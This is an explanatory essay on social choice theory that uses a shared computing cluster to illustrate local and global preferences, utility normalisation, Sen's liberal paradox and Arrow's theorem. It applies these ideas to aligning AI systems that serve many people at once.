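# Combining People's Preferences When They Compete for Shared Resources

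## Local and global preferences, and a case of shared computing power

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into one ranking or decision. Economists and philosophers have studied it mostly with elections and income distribution in mind. Artificial intelligence researchers study it too because they build systems that act for many people at once. The problem is most acute when people share a limited resource, since whatever one person uses is unavailable to the others.

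A small example shows most of the difficulties. Ten people share a cluster, a group of linked computers that gives them 100 hours of computing a day. Ada wants all 100 hours for protein simulations and Ben wants all 100 to train a speech recogniser, so together they want 200 hours. The other eight have smaller jobs, and on some days none. Ada and Ben both have a genuine use for every hour, so nobody can resolve the conflict by showing that one of them is lying or wasteful.

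Ada's wish for the hours is a *local preference*, meaning a preference about her own life, projects or share of a resource. This is sometimes called a "personal preference". Suppose she also thinks Ben's project wastes electricity and wants him to have fewer hours, even if she gets none of them. That is an *external preference*, a preference about what another particular person has or does. External preferences can also be kind. Carla, one of the eight, hopes that Ben gets more hours because he is her friend. A *global preference* is about how the whole should go, for instance how to divide a resource among everyone or which shared projects should exist. Dev, another of the eight, wants everyone with a job to run to get at least 5 hours a day, and he would want this even if his own hours were safe.

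One person can hold all of these at once. In *existential self determination*, Leake wants a successor to his present self to exist in the future, and perhaps some other minds too. He also wants everyone else's wishes about which minds should exist to count as much as his own. An AI system would then weigh all these wishes against the computing power they require and the conflicts between people. A global preference can also concern the procedure rather than the result. For example, somebody on the cluster might care little who gets the hours so long as a lottery decides. *Consistency between Tastes and Values*, a paper on social choice, separates "end-values", such as the view that the first settlers in a country may object to newcomers, from "aggregation-values", which restrict how individual tastes may add up to a social ranking.

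### The same words in other hands

Other authors divide preferences differently. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow's founding paper of modern social choice theory, separates a person's tastes from the person's values. Tastes rank states of society by what the person consumes in each. Values rank the same states after the person has added general standards of equity, or the urge to keep up with the neighbours. Arrow's tastes are close to local preferences, but his values are broader than global preferences because they are the complete ranking, local wishes included. He also thought the boundary was blurred, because the pleasure someone takes in a neighbour's well-kept lawn differs only slightly from the pleasure of having one's own. The boundary is also blurred in the cluster example if Ada wants more hours than Ben, whatever the amounts, because her wish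 is both local and external.

BLTC Research's *Preference* says that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin split preferences into personal ones, about what I do or get, and external ones, about what other people do or get. Ada's grudge against Ben and Dev's floor of 5 hours are both external. Michaelgheller's *Ronald Dworkin, Impersonal-Personal Preferences for Equality of Welfare* quotes Dworkin on "political preferences", which are about how a community's goods, resources and opportunities should be distributed to others. This category is closer to "global", though it leaves out the holder's own share.

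Derek Parfit (1984) used "global" differently in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*. He called a preference global if it is about one's whole life, or some part of it considered as a whole, and local if it is about a particular thing within it. He imagined injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with a very strong desire for another dose, which you can always fulfil because supplies never run out. The injections bring neither pleasure nor pain. You have many satisfied local desires and a global preference not to be an addict. Both are about your own life, so both are local preferences in the sense used for the cluster. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, use the two terms to describe how far an AI system's preferences are consistent with one another. From here on, "local", "external" and "global" have only the meanings given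 for Ada, Carla and Dev.

### What a utility function represents

Before combining people's preferences, someone has to decide which preferences to record, and the choice is not obvious. A research brief by the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich (IEAI, 2026) distinguishes revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Ada asks for 100 hours every day, but she might ask for 70 if she knew that her simulations stop improving after that. For now, we assume that Ada and Ben are rational and informed, so their revealed and ideal preferences are the same.

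The crudest record of Ada's preferences is a ranking, such as 100 hours over 50, and 50 over none. A ranking doesn't determine how she would choose under uncertainty, for example whether she would take a sure 50 hours over a coin toss between 100 and none. A *utility function* represents one person's preferences, including those between gambles, by assigning a number to each outcome.

To build Ada's utility function, we assign 0 to 0 hours and 1 to 100 hours. We then offer her a choice between a sure 50 hours and a lottery that gives her 100 hours with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and vary *p* until she is indifferent. If that happens at *p* = 0.7, her utility for 50 hours is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which would make sense if 50 hours were enough for most of her work. Ben is indifferent at *p* = 0.5, so his utility for 50 hours is 0.5.

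John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions. One condition is that the person can compare any two outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people always can, because some of their values may have no common measure. The assumption causes little trouble for hours on a cluster, where more is plainly better, but it causes more when Dev has to weigh fairness among ten colleagues against progress in protein science.

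The starting numbers, 0 and 1, were arbitrary. If we multiply all of Ada's utilities by 1,000 and add 40, they become 40, 740 and 1,040. The lottery at *p* = 0.7 is now worth 0.7 × 1,040 + 0.3 × 40 = 740, the same as the sure 50 hours, so the new numbers imply the same choices as the old. In general, if *U* represents someone's preferences, so does *aU* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. A utility function has no natural zero or unit, much like a temperature scale.

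It follows that the numbers carry no information about whether Ada wants the hours more than Ben does. The trouble appears as soon as someone adds them up:

| Hours to Ada / Ben | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Sum | Ben's utility × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 0 / 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The even split has the highest sum on the first scale, but giving Ben the whole cluster has the highest sum on the second, although neither his preferences nor Ada's have changed. Adding utilities therefore requires rescaling them first, which is called normalisation, and being able to defend the chosen scale. Arrow assumed that utility is not measurable in any sense that matters for welfare, and avoided the issue by working only with rankings.

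### What efficiency rules out, and what it leaves open

Pareto efficiency is one test that needs no common scale. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. On a day when only Ada and Ben have jobs, giving Ada 60 hours and Ben 30 while leaving 10 unused is inefficient, because the unused hours could help one of them without hurting the other.

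Moving to 70/30, 65/35 or 60/40 would each be a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits at least one person and harms none, so the Pareto criterion alone doesn't determine who should get the extra share. Arrow made the same point about a tax on a single commodity. Abolishing the tax and redistributing income suitably would leave everyone better off, but many redistributions would do that, so society needs another criterion to choose one before it can act.

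Every division that uses all 100 hours is Pareto efficient, because any extra hour for Ben would have to come from Ada. This is true at 50/50, at 90/10, and at 100/0, where Ben has nothing. An efficient division is not necessarily better than an inefficient one. Giving each of them 45 hours and wasting 10 is inefficient, and giving Ada all 100 is efficient, but the Pareto test does not rank the two because Ben would lose by the switch.

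A rule allowing only changes that hurt nobody would protect Ada's current share for good, even if she has been taking 100 hours a day only because she happened to reach the cluster first. Arrow saw no reason to limit a society to such changes unless it is prepared to defend the status quo on ethical grounds.

This analysis counts only local preferences. If a third person with no jobs of his own hates to see Ada or Ben get anything, every hour they use makes him worse off, so leaving the cluster switched off counts as efficient. Global preferences can also make an efficient split inefficient. If Ada and Ben both dislike seeing anyone go without, and each therefore prefers 90/10 to 100/0, then 100/0 is no longer efficient. Even efficiency, the weakest test in the subject, depends on an earlier decision about which preferences to count.

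To choose one of the efficient divisions, the group needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or decision. Examples include majority voting and maximising the sum of normalised utilities. Always splitting the hours evenly is also a rule, though a crude one, because it produces the same division whatever people want.

### Why this is a problem for AI alignment

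AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. With one person, there is at least a single set of wishes to follow. But if Ada and Ben each have an assistant that serves them perfectly, each assistant will request 100 hours of computing time for its user. Loyalty to each user doesn't settle the conflict between them. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post, argues that people are not aligned with each other at any level of social organisation above the individual, which makes it very hard to align a system with humans in general.

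If the ten hand the scheduling to one AI system, however it allocates the hours will amount to some combination of their preferences. Even serving only Ada combines them, by giving the other nine people's preferences a weight of zero. The system will act on some combination whether its builders choose one or leave it to accident.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the common view that such a system should maximise the satisfaction of people's aggregate preferences, which they identify as one of four theses behind current practice. The preferences people report may not track their welfare or what is morally acceptable, finding the optimum may be computationally infeasible, and people may gain by misreporting what they want. They propose instead that there be many AI systems, each following norms that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. These are good objections to combining all preferences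 into a single score, but they do not remove the need for aggregation in the broad sense, because ten people negotiating a norm for their scheduler still have to turn ten opinions into one norm, and someone has to decide what happens if they fail.

### Dividing, choosing and training

For people who share a computing cluster, combining preferences can mean quite different tasks, and a method that suits one may fail at another.

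Dividing the 100 hours is the simplest case to picture. Each person gets an amount, the amounts can differ, and Ben gets no use from Ada's hours. Majority voting works badly here because six of the ten people can vote themselves about 16.7 hours each and leave the other four with nothing. A market would avoid that abuse, but Arrow observed that markets reflect only tastes. If people bought and sold hours, the price would reflect Ada's local preference but would not directly reflect Dev's wish that nobody get fewer than 5 hours.

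Other questions have one answer for everybody. The cluster cannot move to a new building for Ada and stay where it is for Ben. Voting is the familiar way to settle such questions. In formal theory, voting on a shared question and dividing a resource look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the alternatives in Arrow's framework may be candidates in an election or whole distributions of income, so a division of hours is just one more alternative to rank. In practice, it matters a great deal whether people can have different things. pleiotroth's *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* imagines three flatmates, two of whom want red walls and one of whom wants blue. Blending the votes gives purple everywhere. The flatmates would probably be happier with blue walls in the third of the flat where the blue voter spends most time, and red in the rest.

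So people can sometimes divide a resource instead of making a collective choice, and each person gets what they want within their own share. This works for local preferences but not for global ones, which are about the whole resource. If Carla wants nobody to use the cluster for building surveillance tools, full control of her own 10 hours does not give her that. For such cases, pleiotroth suggests giving global preferences a weak effect everywhere except in parts where they conflict with what the people there want.

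Training one AI model for everyone has features of both. Suppose the ten train a shared assistant by comparing pairs of its answers, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that learns to score answers. All ten then use the same assistant. They have settled how it behaves in countless situations that none of them looked at, perhaps without ever holding anything like a vote. Some of their disagreements can still end in a division, because the assistant can be brief with Ada, who likes brevity, and give Ben the reasons he asks for. But it needs one policy on whether to help a user jump the queue, and Ada's and Ben's judgments on that push the training in opposite directions.

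To settle Ada's and Ben's claims, the group must decide which preferences count on this question, put them on a common scale, and choose a rule to combine them, roughly in that order. It then uses the rule to assign hours to each person. If the rule allows several divisions, or if Ada or Ben refuses to accept it, the ten people can turn to what they want for the cluster as a whole. Some solutions skip a step; an equal split, for example, needs no common scale. But every solution requires the group to decide whose preferences count, since even an equal split depends on deciding that only these ten people have a claim.

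## Deciding whose preferences count on which question

All ten people have a claim on the cluster, but that doesn't mean all ten should have a say in every question about it. Nobody thinks the group should vote on what Ada names her files. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen started from the common complaint that majority rule would let a nosy majority decide whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He proved that even a very weak protection against this can conflict with the Pareto principle.

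### Two readers and one book

Sen placed three conditions on an aggregation rule. It must give an answer whatever preferences people have. It must obey the weak Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks the preferred outcome higher. And it must respect minimal liberalism, under which at least two people each have at least one pair of outcomes whose ranking they alone decide. For Ada, the pair might be "Ada sleeps on her back" and "Ada sleeps on her belly", with everything else unchanged. The rule must rank the two as Ada does, even if the other nine disagree.

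His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. The prude would like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would enjoy the book, and would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford machine-learning textbook, writes out the full rankings:

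| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether each man reads the book is his own affair. The prude would rather not read it, so the rule must rank "nobody reads it" above "prude reads it". The lewd man would rather read it, so the rule must rank "lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "prude reads it" to "lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the rule must rank them that way too. These three rankings form a cycle in which every outcome ranks below another, so the rule has no best outcome to choose.

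The same thing can happen on the cluster, where Ada and Ben each control what runs on their own hours. Ben has written a gruesome simulation of a public execution for a video game, and the software licence allows only one run. Ada finds the simulation disgusting and hopes that nobody runs it. If somebody must, she would rather run it on her own hours and delete the output unseen than have Ben enjoy watching it. Ben wants it to run, preferably on Ada's hours, because it would amuse him to have her host it. If the scheduler cancels the simulation, it overrides Ben's preference about his own hours. If it runs the simulation on Ada's hours, it overrides her preference about hers. If it runs the simulation on Ben's hours, both of them would have preferred Ada's.

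The same problem can arise without a single copy or a single run. Suppose Ada and Ben can each run their jobs by day or by night, and neither's choice limits the other's. Both prefer to run by day, when they are awake to see the results. But they have quarrelled, and each cares more about making the other run at night than about running by day themselves. If each decides when to run their own jobs, both choose the day, even though both would prefer that they both ran at night.

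Sen's theorem assumes less than Arrow's better-known impossibility theorem about voting. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) points out that Sen's theorem doesn't require the social ranking to be transitive, or the ranking of two outcomes to depend only on how people rank those two. The paper applies the theorem to two people whose feedback trains an AI model and who rank three outputs: that a certain political party is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. This example is less convincing than the one about the book, because the model's answer goes to everyone, and it is hard to see why the choice between two such statements would be either person's private business.

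### Ways out of the circle

Anyone who wants a consistent rule has to give up one of Sen's conditions or redefine what a right is. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* traces the debate over this choice from 1970 into the 1990s, and the legal scholar Howard Chang (2000) reviews the main positions in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. The philosopher Robert Nozick kept the rights and let a social ranking settle only what remains after people have exercised them. Ben would then run his simulation even though he and Ada both prefer something else. Other writers have kept the Pareto principle and dropped the rights whenever the two clash. Sen himself concluded that society should sometimes refuse a change that everyone prefers, if the preferences behind it are illiberal.

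A weaker kind of right avoids the clash. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) lets a person decide only between options that leave everyone else's utility exactly as it was. This is compatible with a group utility that is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights:

*U* = α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₙ*u*ₙ + β

If two options differ only in Ada's utility, the other terms in the sum are equal, so the sum can never rank the options against her. But this right holds only when nobody else cares which option is chosen. It protects neither Ada nor Ben in the simulation case, because Ada's utility depends on what Ben runs, even if he runs it in private. A single colleague who disliked everything Ben did could take the right away from him entirely.

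Another approach is to limit the preferences. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the conflict arises only when people have *nosy* preferences, meaning preferences about what others do in their own sphere. In the simulation case, only one person would have to change. If Ben didn't care what Ada hosts, he would rank his own hours first, the two would no longer agree that Ada's hours are better than his, and he would run it himself. Sen hoped that people might secure liberty by respecting one another's personal choices. But a scheduler's designer can't choose its users' characters and can only ignore their nosy preferences. Ignoring these preferences keeps the rights but violates the Pareto principle, because the simulation then runs on Ben's hours although he and Ada would both rather it ran on hers.

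Relying on tolerant neighbours is even less attractive to republicans, the political philosophers who hold that you are unfree if your choices depend on other people's goodwill. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* gives a formal sketch of republican freedom and finds that a version of Sen's paradox applies to it too. The paper argues that restricting people's preferences is not an easy way to avoid this version of the paradox.

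Some preferences about other people are harmless. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) compares Pareto improvements with improvements under a version of John Stuart Mill's principle that people should run their own affairs. The two coincide when preferences are nonpaternalistic, roughly meaning that people who care about others go by the others' interests rather than their own idea of how others should live. Carla wants Ben to have more hours because he wants them, so her preference doesn't conflict with his on a question that is his to decide.

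In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people trade away their rights. Ada could agree to host the simulation if Ben agrees not to run it on his own hours. Both prefer this to what they would get by exercising their rights, so they both agree, and nobody overrides either of them. A liberal would have little reason to stop the deal, since that would mean protecting Ada and Ben from their own preferences.

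Sen objected that under this scheme the meddling preference always overrides the personal right. Chang answers that this happens only when the person who holds the right also has a meddling preference and cares more about it than about the right. Sen also doubted that such contracts would work, since the lewd man can't easily make sure that the prude reads the book. On a cluster this practical problem is minor, because the job log records what ran. A harder objection is that Ben may refuse the deal on principle, because he believes people should mind their own business, even though the deal would make him happier. If the Pareto principle is about happiness, it still conflicts with liberty. Chang replies that if Ben refuses, he doesn't prefer the deal all things considered, so nobody has gone against a unanimous preference. That seems right if we should respect the preferences Ben would act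 on, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks happiness is what matters.

Sometimes Ada and Ben don't need a contract. When Ada has to decide first, she knows that Ben will run the simulation if she doesn't, so she runs it herself, and both get an outcome they prefer. Taking turns doesn't help in the quarrel over day and night, because Ben does better by taking the day whatever Ada has chosen. In that case they need an enforceable promise.

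### Filtering out preferences about other people

In a trade, Ada gives up a right of her own to act on her interest in Ben's affairs. When a scheduler adds up everyone's utility, people's dislike of Ben can harm him without their giving up anything. Suppose that, on an agreed common scale, losing all his hours would lower Ben's utility by 0.8, and the mere thought of it would raise the utility of each of the other nine people by 0.1. The sum then favours taking his hours away, by 0.9 to 0.8, even if nobody else uses them.

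R. M. Hare, a philosopher who defended utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total utility), dismissed such examples as unrealistic, arguing that real hatred is never intense enough to outweigh its victims' suffering. Chang answers that hatred needn't be intense if enough people share it. Halving the weight of hostile wishes only raises the number of hostile colleagues needed to outweigh Ben's loss from nine to seventeen. To protect Ben however many colleagues are hostile, the scheduler has to give such wishes no weight.

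Dworkin wanted to exclude all external preferences. In his example, a white applicant may favour a law school that excludes black students because this improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Counting external preferences, he argued, is a form of double counting. When Ada and Ben compete for hours, each person's wish counts once. If Carla's fondness for Ben also counts, his claim gets extra weight, and Ada loses hours because Carla likes Ben better.

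The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued the opposite, that Carla has one set of preferences like everyone else and ignoring part of it undercounts her. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting convinces only someone who has already decided that external preferences should not count. Dworkin later explained that the phrase "double counting" only summarized his fuller argument, which is about consistency. Utilitarians weigh everyone's preferences equally, so they can't be neutral towards a Nazi's wish that Jews have fewer of their preferences satisfied, because that wish contradicts the equality on which the weighing is based.

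This argument excludes not only Nazi preferences but every preference that comes from a rival moral theory, including Dev's egalitarian wish that everyone get at least 5 hours. It is also doubtful that counting such preferences is contradictory. A utilitarian can think Dev mistaken and still count what he wants, as the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell do when they treat a taste for fairness like any other taste. Chang accepts that their position is logically consistent but objects that it turns the utilitarian into a pollster who carries out popular views he considers false, sometimes at the expense of people who don't share them.

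The economist John Harsanyi instead excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but at first kept those based on altruism towards family and friends. He thought that utilitarian duties rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite. This filter would count Carla's friendship for Ben but exclude a rival's envy. To apply it, though, the scheduler would have to know people's motives. Ada says she wants Ben to have fewer hours because his project wastes electricity, but her request would look the same if she were merely envious. Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's wider exclusion, which also covers altruism. This makes it easier to treat spite and friendship alike, but it means Carla's friendship for Ben no longer counts.

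Dworkin went further and excluded even preferences about one's own life if they depend on moral views about others. Suppose Dev takes only 8 hours a day so that his colleagues can have more. If his reason for wanting less doesn't count, a scheduler that maximises the satisfaction of all other preferences will give him extra hours against his will. Chang thinks this goes too far. He would count moral convictions when they shape what people want for themselves, and ignore them when people want to impose them on others. He would also apply the filter only when preferences conflict, so if Ada and Ben both prefer something with their external preferences included, they get it.

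In AI systems, even this milder filter would discard many preferences. *Aggregation* gives examples of nosy preferences that include not wanting others to see bomb-building instructions, caring that others get fair treatment, and preferring that AI systems not deceive users. The category covers both external and global preferences. Local preferences would make up for some of the loss. People who live near the bomb-maker have a local preference for staying alive, so a system that ignored disapproval would still have a reason to withhold the instructions. But no local preference would replace Dev's view about fairness, and without views like his, the group would also lose one way to settle claims that local preferences leave tied.

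### When one person cares about another

Kindness causes a problem of its own when a group adds up utilities. Suppose, for this calculation only, that Ada and Ben each get satisfaction equal to the square root of their hours, so that 25 hours give 5 and 100 hours give 10, and that these numbers are comparable. If neither cares about the other, the sum is highest when each has 50 hours. Now let Ada's utility include half of Ben's satisfaction. Writing *a* for her satisfaction and *b* for his, we get:

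Ada's utility + Ben's utility = (*a* + 0.5*b*) + *b* = *a* + 1.5*b*

This sum is highest when Ada has about 31 hours and Ben about 69. Ada has lost 19 hours by being kind.

If Ada and Ben care about each other, the calculation is circular, because each person's utility depends on the other's. If two lovers care only about each other, any utilities are consistent as long as they are equal. With weaker concern, there is a single solution. For example, suppose that each of five people has a utility equal to their own satisfaction plus 0.1 times the utility of each of the others, except that Dev's multiplier is 0.2. Solving the five equations and adding the utilities gives a total in which each person's own satisfaction has a weight proportional to 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is that person's multiplier. Dev's weight is proportional to 1/1.2 and everyone else's to 1/1.1, so his own satisfaction counts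 about 8% less than theirs because he cares more about others. A perfectly selfish sixth person would have a higher weight than any of them, because their multiplier would be zero.

One remedy is to count people's concern only for what others want for themselves, leaving out what those others want for third parties. Dev would still be the most willing to help, and his colleagues would no longer care less about him than about one another. But his own satisfaction would still count about 7% less than each of theirs. It has a weight of 1.4 in the new total (1 from himself and 0.1 from each of the other four), while each of theirs has a weight of 1.5. To make the weights equal, the group has to leave concern for others out of the sum entirely.

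The objection to ignoring Ada's concern for Ben is that it disrespects her, because that concern is part of what she wants. Caring about him may include caring about the people he cares about. It might even be right for the group to give her own hours less weight, since she gets some of what she wants whenever Ben does well. But a group that adds up utilities in full, including concern for others, gives its members a reason to become more selfish or pretend to be. If we think of the group as a coalition whose members agree to weigh one another's wishes, adding up utilities in full also penalises anyone who cared about the others before joining. One can reply that only people who adopt such concern as a strategy need a reward for it, and that someone who simply cares has no complaint, but a scheduler can hardly tell the two apart.

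One way to decide is to give Ada and Ben 50 hours each and let Ada pass on as many of hers as she likes. With her concern for Ben included, Ada's utility is about 9.7 at 31/69 and about 10.6 at 50/50. She prefers the equal split, so respect for her wishes can't justify giving Ben the larger share, and under this rule she would keep all 50 hours. If she instead cared about Ben's satisfaction twice as much as her own, both of them would prefer 20/80 to 50/50. A scheduler that ignored her concern would insist on a split they both reject, but under this rule she would give 30 of her hours to Ben.

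### Giving a say only to people with a stake

Ada can give hours away without consulting anyone because they are hers. A more ambitious proposal extends this by treating the world as many separate projects and combining, for each project, only the preferences of the people with a stake in it, rather than collecting everyone's preferences about everything and then filtering them. A household would decide about its own home and a person about their own life, while the cluster's cooling system has ten stakeholders. People need an aggregation rule only for what they share, and they can use different rules for different projects.

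Suppose somebody wants to keep an elephant at home. If a planner adds up the whole town's preferences, the owner can keep the elephant only as long as the town is sympathetic. If the home is a separate project, the owner only has to be able to afford it. Neighbours who like elephants can help with the upkeep without gaining a say over the owner's life.

The same boundary around the home would let the owner torture the elephant, because the distress of people outside would not count. A planner who counted everyone's preferences would treat the cruelty like pollution, since it distresses a great many people, even those who never see it, and would charge the owner for the harm. The owner probably couldn't pay, and might have to settle for an artificial elephant that only appears to suffer.

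Adding up preferences is a fragile protection, however. If enough people enjoy cruelty, the total will favour allowing the torture, and if those people are powerful, they can refuse to join any arrangement that would stop them, as hostile parties can in bargaining generally. It is also odd to object to torture because it upsets the neighbours, when the elephant has far more at stake than they do. If an animal's interest in not suffering counts as a stake, with somebody appointed to speak for it, then the owner is not the only one with a stake, and the boundary around his home does not cover what he does to the animal.

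Much therefore depends on what counts as a stake. If Ada's disgust at the simulation counts, everyone has a stake in everything and the limit excludes nobody. If only harm counts, and disgust is not harm, Ada has no say over what Ben runs on his own hours. Carla's objection to surveillance tools still counts, because such tools can harm people who never agreed to them. Counting only harm is close to Mill's rule that society may interfere with people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and it gives sensible answers in most cases that could arise on the cluster. But the ten still have to settle together what harm is and who can suffer it, and none of them can exclude the others from that decision.

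## Making different people's preferences comparable

Once the ten have decided who has a say over the day's hours, they still have to combine what those people want. Suppose only Ada, Ben and Carla have jobs today, and each wants as many hours as possible. The least demanding method is to ask each person to rank the possible divisions and use only the rankings, so nobody has to judge how strongly anyone else wants anything.

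### Voting on shares

Each division below lists Ada's, Ben's and Carla's hours, in that order. Ada proposes (50, 50, 0). Carla would get nothing, so she offers Ada a better deal, (60, 0, 40), and the two of them outvote Ben. Ben then offers Carla (0, 45, 55), and he and Carla outvote Ada. But Ada and Ben both prefer (50, 50, 0) to that, so the voting returns to Ada's first proposal.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
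|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | (60, 0, 40) | (50, 50, 0) | (0, 45, 55) |
| Ben | (50, 50, 0) | (0, 45, 55) | (60, 0, 40) |
| Carla | (0, 45, 55) | (60, 0, 40) | (50, 50, 0) |

Every division loses to some other division, because two people can always take the third person's hours and split them. Even the equal split loses to (50, 50, 0). If the three people vote between two divisions, and then between the winner and the remaining division, the one that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result.

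Majority voting does better when the alternatives lie along a line. Suppose the three are deciding how many hours to set aside for backups. Ada's ideal is 5, Ben's is 10 and Carla's is 30, and each of them likes a number less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Then 10 beats every smaller number because Ben and Carla vote for it, and every larger number because Ada and Ben do. The economist Duncan Black studied such "single-peaked" preferences in 1948. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, report his result that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking whenever the number of voters is odd. Divisions of hours among three people can't be arranged along a line in this way, since Ada can gain at Ben's expense, at Carla's, or at both.

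### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one rule, and a cleverer one might avoid the circle. Arrow's theorem shows that any rule based on rankings alone runs into trouble once there are at least three alternatives. It places four conditions on the rule:

- *Unrestricted domain*: whatever rankings people hold, the rule produces a social ranking without cycles.
- *Weak Pareto*: as in Sen's theorem, a preference that everyone shares prevails.
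- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social order of *x* and *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second avoids cycles but fails the third, because moving some other alternative up or down a person's list can change which of *x* and *y* has more points.

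The proof shows that a single person must be decisive. A group is decisive if its members get their way on any pair of alternatives they agree about, whatever everyone else wants. By the Pareto condition, all three people together are decisive. Now suppose that Ada and Ben are decisive as a pair, and take the rankings in the table. Both prefer (50, 50, 0) to (0, 45, 55), so the social ranking must put (50, 50, 0) above (0, 45, 55). It must also place (60, 0, 40). If it puts (60, 0, 40) level with (50, 50, 0) or higher, then (60, 0, 40) also ranks above (0, 45, 55), and Ada gets her way against the other two. If it puts (60, 0, 40) below (50, 50, 0), Ben gets his way against the other two.

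One such victory is enough to make someone a dictator. Suppose Ada won on alternatives *x* and *y*. By independence, she wins on that pair whenever Ben and Carla both oppose her. Now suppose she ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above a third alternative *z*, while Ben and Carla both rank *y* above the other two. The social ranking puts *x* above *y* because Ada wins there, and *y* above *z* because everyone agrees, so it must put *x* above *z*. This holds however Ben and Carla rank *x* against *z*, so Ada gets her way on that pair whatever they think. Repeating the argument with other alternatives gives her every pair. In larger groups, the same two steps reduce any decisive group to a smaller one until one person is left.

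### When people care only about their own share

We can conclude that Ada also prevails on the next pair only if people might rank the alternatives in any order, but people who only want more hours would never choose some orders. For example, Ada will never prefer (0, 45, 55) to (50, 50, 0), so the theorem may not apply to sharing a cluster.

Arrow's impossibility result doesn't hold when there is only one thing to divide. Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004), in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*, point out that only one set of rankings is possible when dividing a cake, because everyone wants more cake and nobody cares about the other slices. Arrow's remaining conditions are then easy to meet. Ranking divisions by the size of the smallest share meets them and favours equal shares, but so does ranking them by the largest share, which favours giving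 one person everything. Since people's rankings never vary, neither rule responds to what people want, and Arrow's conditions don't separate good rules from terrible ones.

The theorem returns when there are two things to divide. Suppose the cluster also has a fixed amount of storage. If one division gives Ada more hours and less storage than another, she could reasonably prefer either, and so could Ben. According to Le Breton and Weymark, no rule satisfies independence, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship over the divisions in which everyone gets some of each good. This holds for two or more people who care only about their own share, always want more of each good, and have the smooth, balanced tastes that economists usually assume. The usual proof finds three divisions that people could rank in any order and applies Arrow's theorem to get a dictator over those three. Two such sets that overlap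 in two divisions must have the same dictator, so a chain of overlapping sets extends that person's power to all the rest. (With only two people the proof needs an extra step, because no three divisions leave both of them completely free.)

A few rules avoid Arrow's conclusion, but none is attractive. If the list includes divisions that leave someone with nothing, a rule can rank every division that gives both Ada and Ben something above all the others, and let Ben decide between any two of those divisions. Ben isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because he can't take everything. But he can take almost everything, and since he always gains by leaving Ada a little less, there is no best division. Another rule works only if all users always have identical tastes for hours and storage. It puts the equal split first and ranks everything else as Ada does.

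Dividing the day into blocks doesn't help much. If four people must each take one of four different time slots, and each cares only about their own slot, Arrow's impossibility result still holds, as it does for larger numbers of people and slots. With three people, there is an exception that makes one person the dictator over three of the six possible assignments and another person the dictator over the other three. Le Breton and Weymark find that when a rule only has to choose from the available divisions, rather than rank them all, it can satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, suitably restated, for some combinations of preferences and feasible sets but not for others.

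### What strength of preference adds

Rankings leave out how much is at stake for each person, which matters a great deal in everyday disputes. If ten more hours could either save Ada's doctorate or let Ben finish a game a day sooner, most people would give the hours to Ada, but a ranking records the two wishes identically.

Utility functions contain more information than rankings, but using them does not by itself avoid Arrow's result. Bordes and colleagues recount that in 1970 Sen extended the result to rules that take whole utility functions as input, provided that rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change the rule's answer. Rescaling can turn Ada's utilities for two divisions into any two numbers in the same order. A rule that considers only these two divisions and must ignore rescaling can therefore use only the fact that Ada prefers one to the other. This reduces her utilities to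 a ranking, so the rule again has a dictator. Bordes and colleagues remark that, in a sense, even choosing the dictator requires comparing people.

If the group can compare people's utilities, it can use many more rules, though different rules need different comparisons. To maximise the sum of utilities, the group must know how a gain for Ada compares with a gain for Ben. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding 40 to all of Ada's utilities raises every option's total by 40 and leaves the decision unchanged. To give priority to whoever is worst off, the group must compare people's levels of utility to identify that person.

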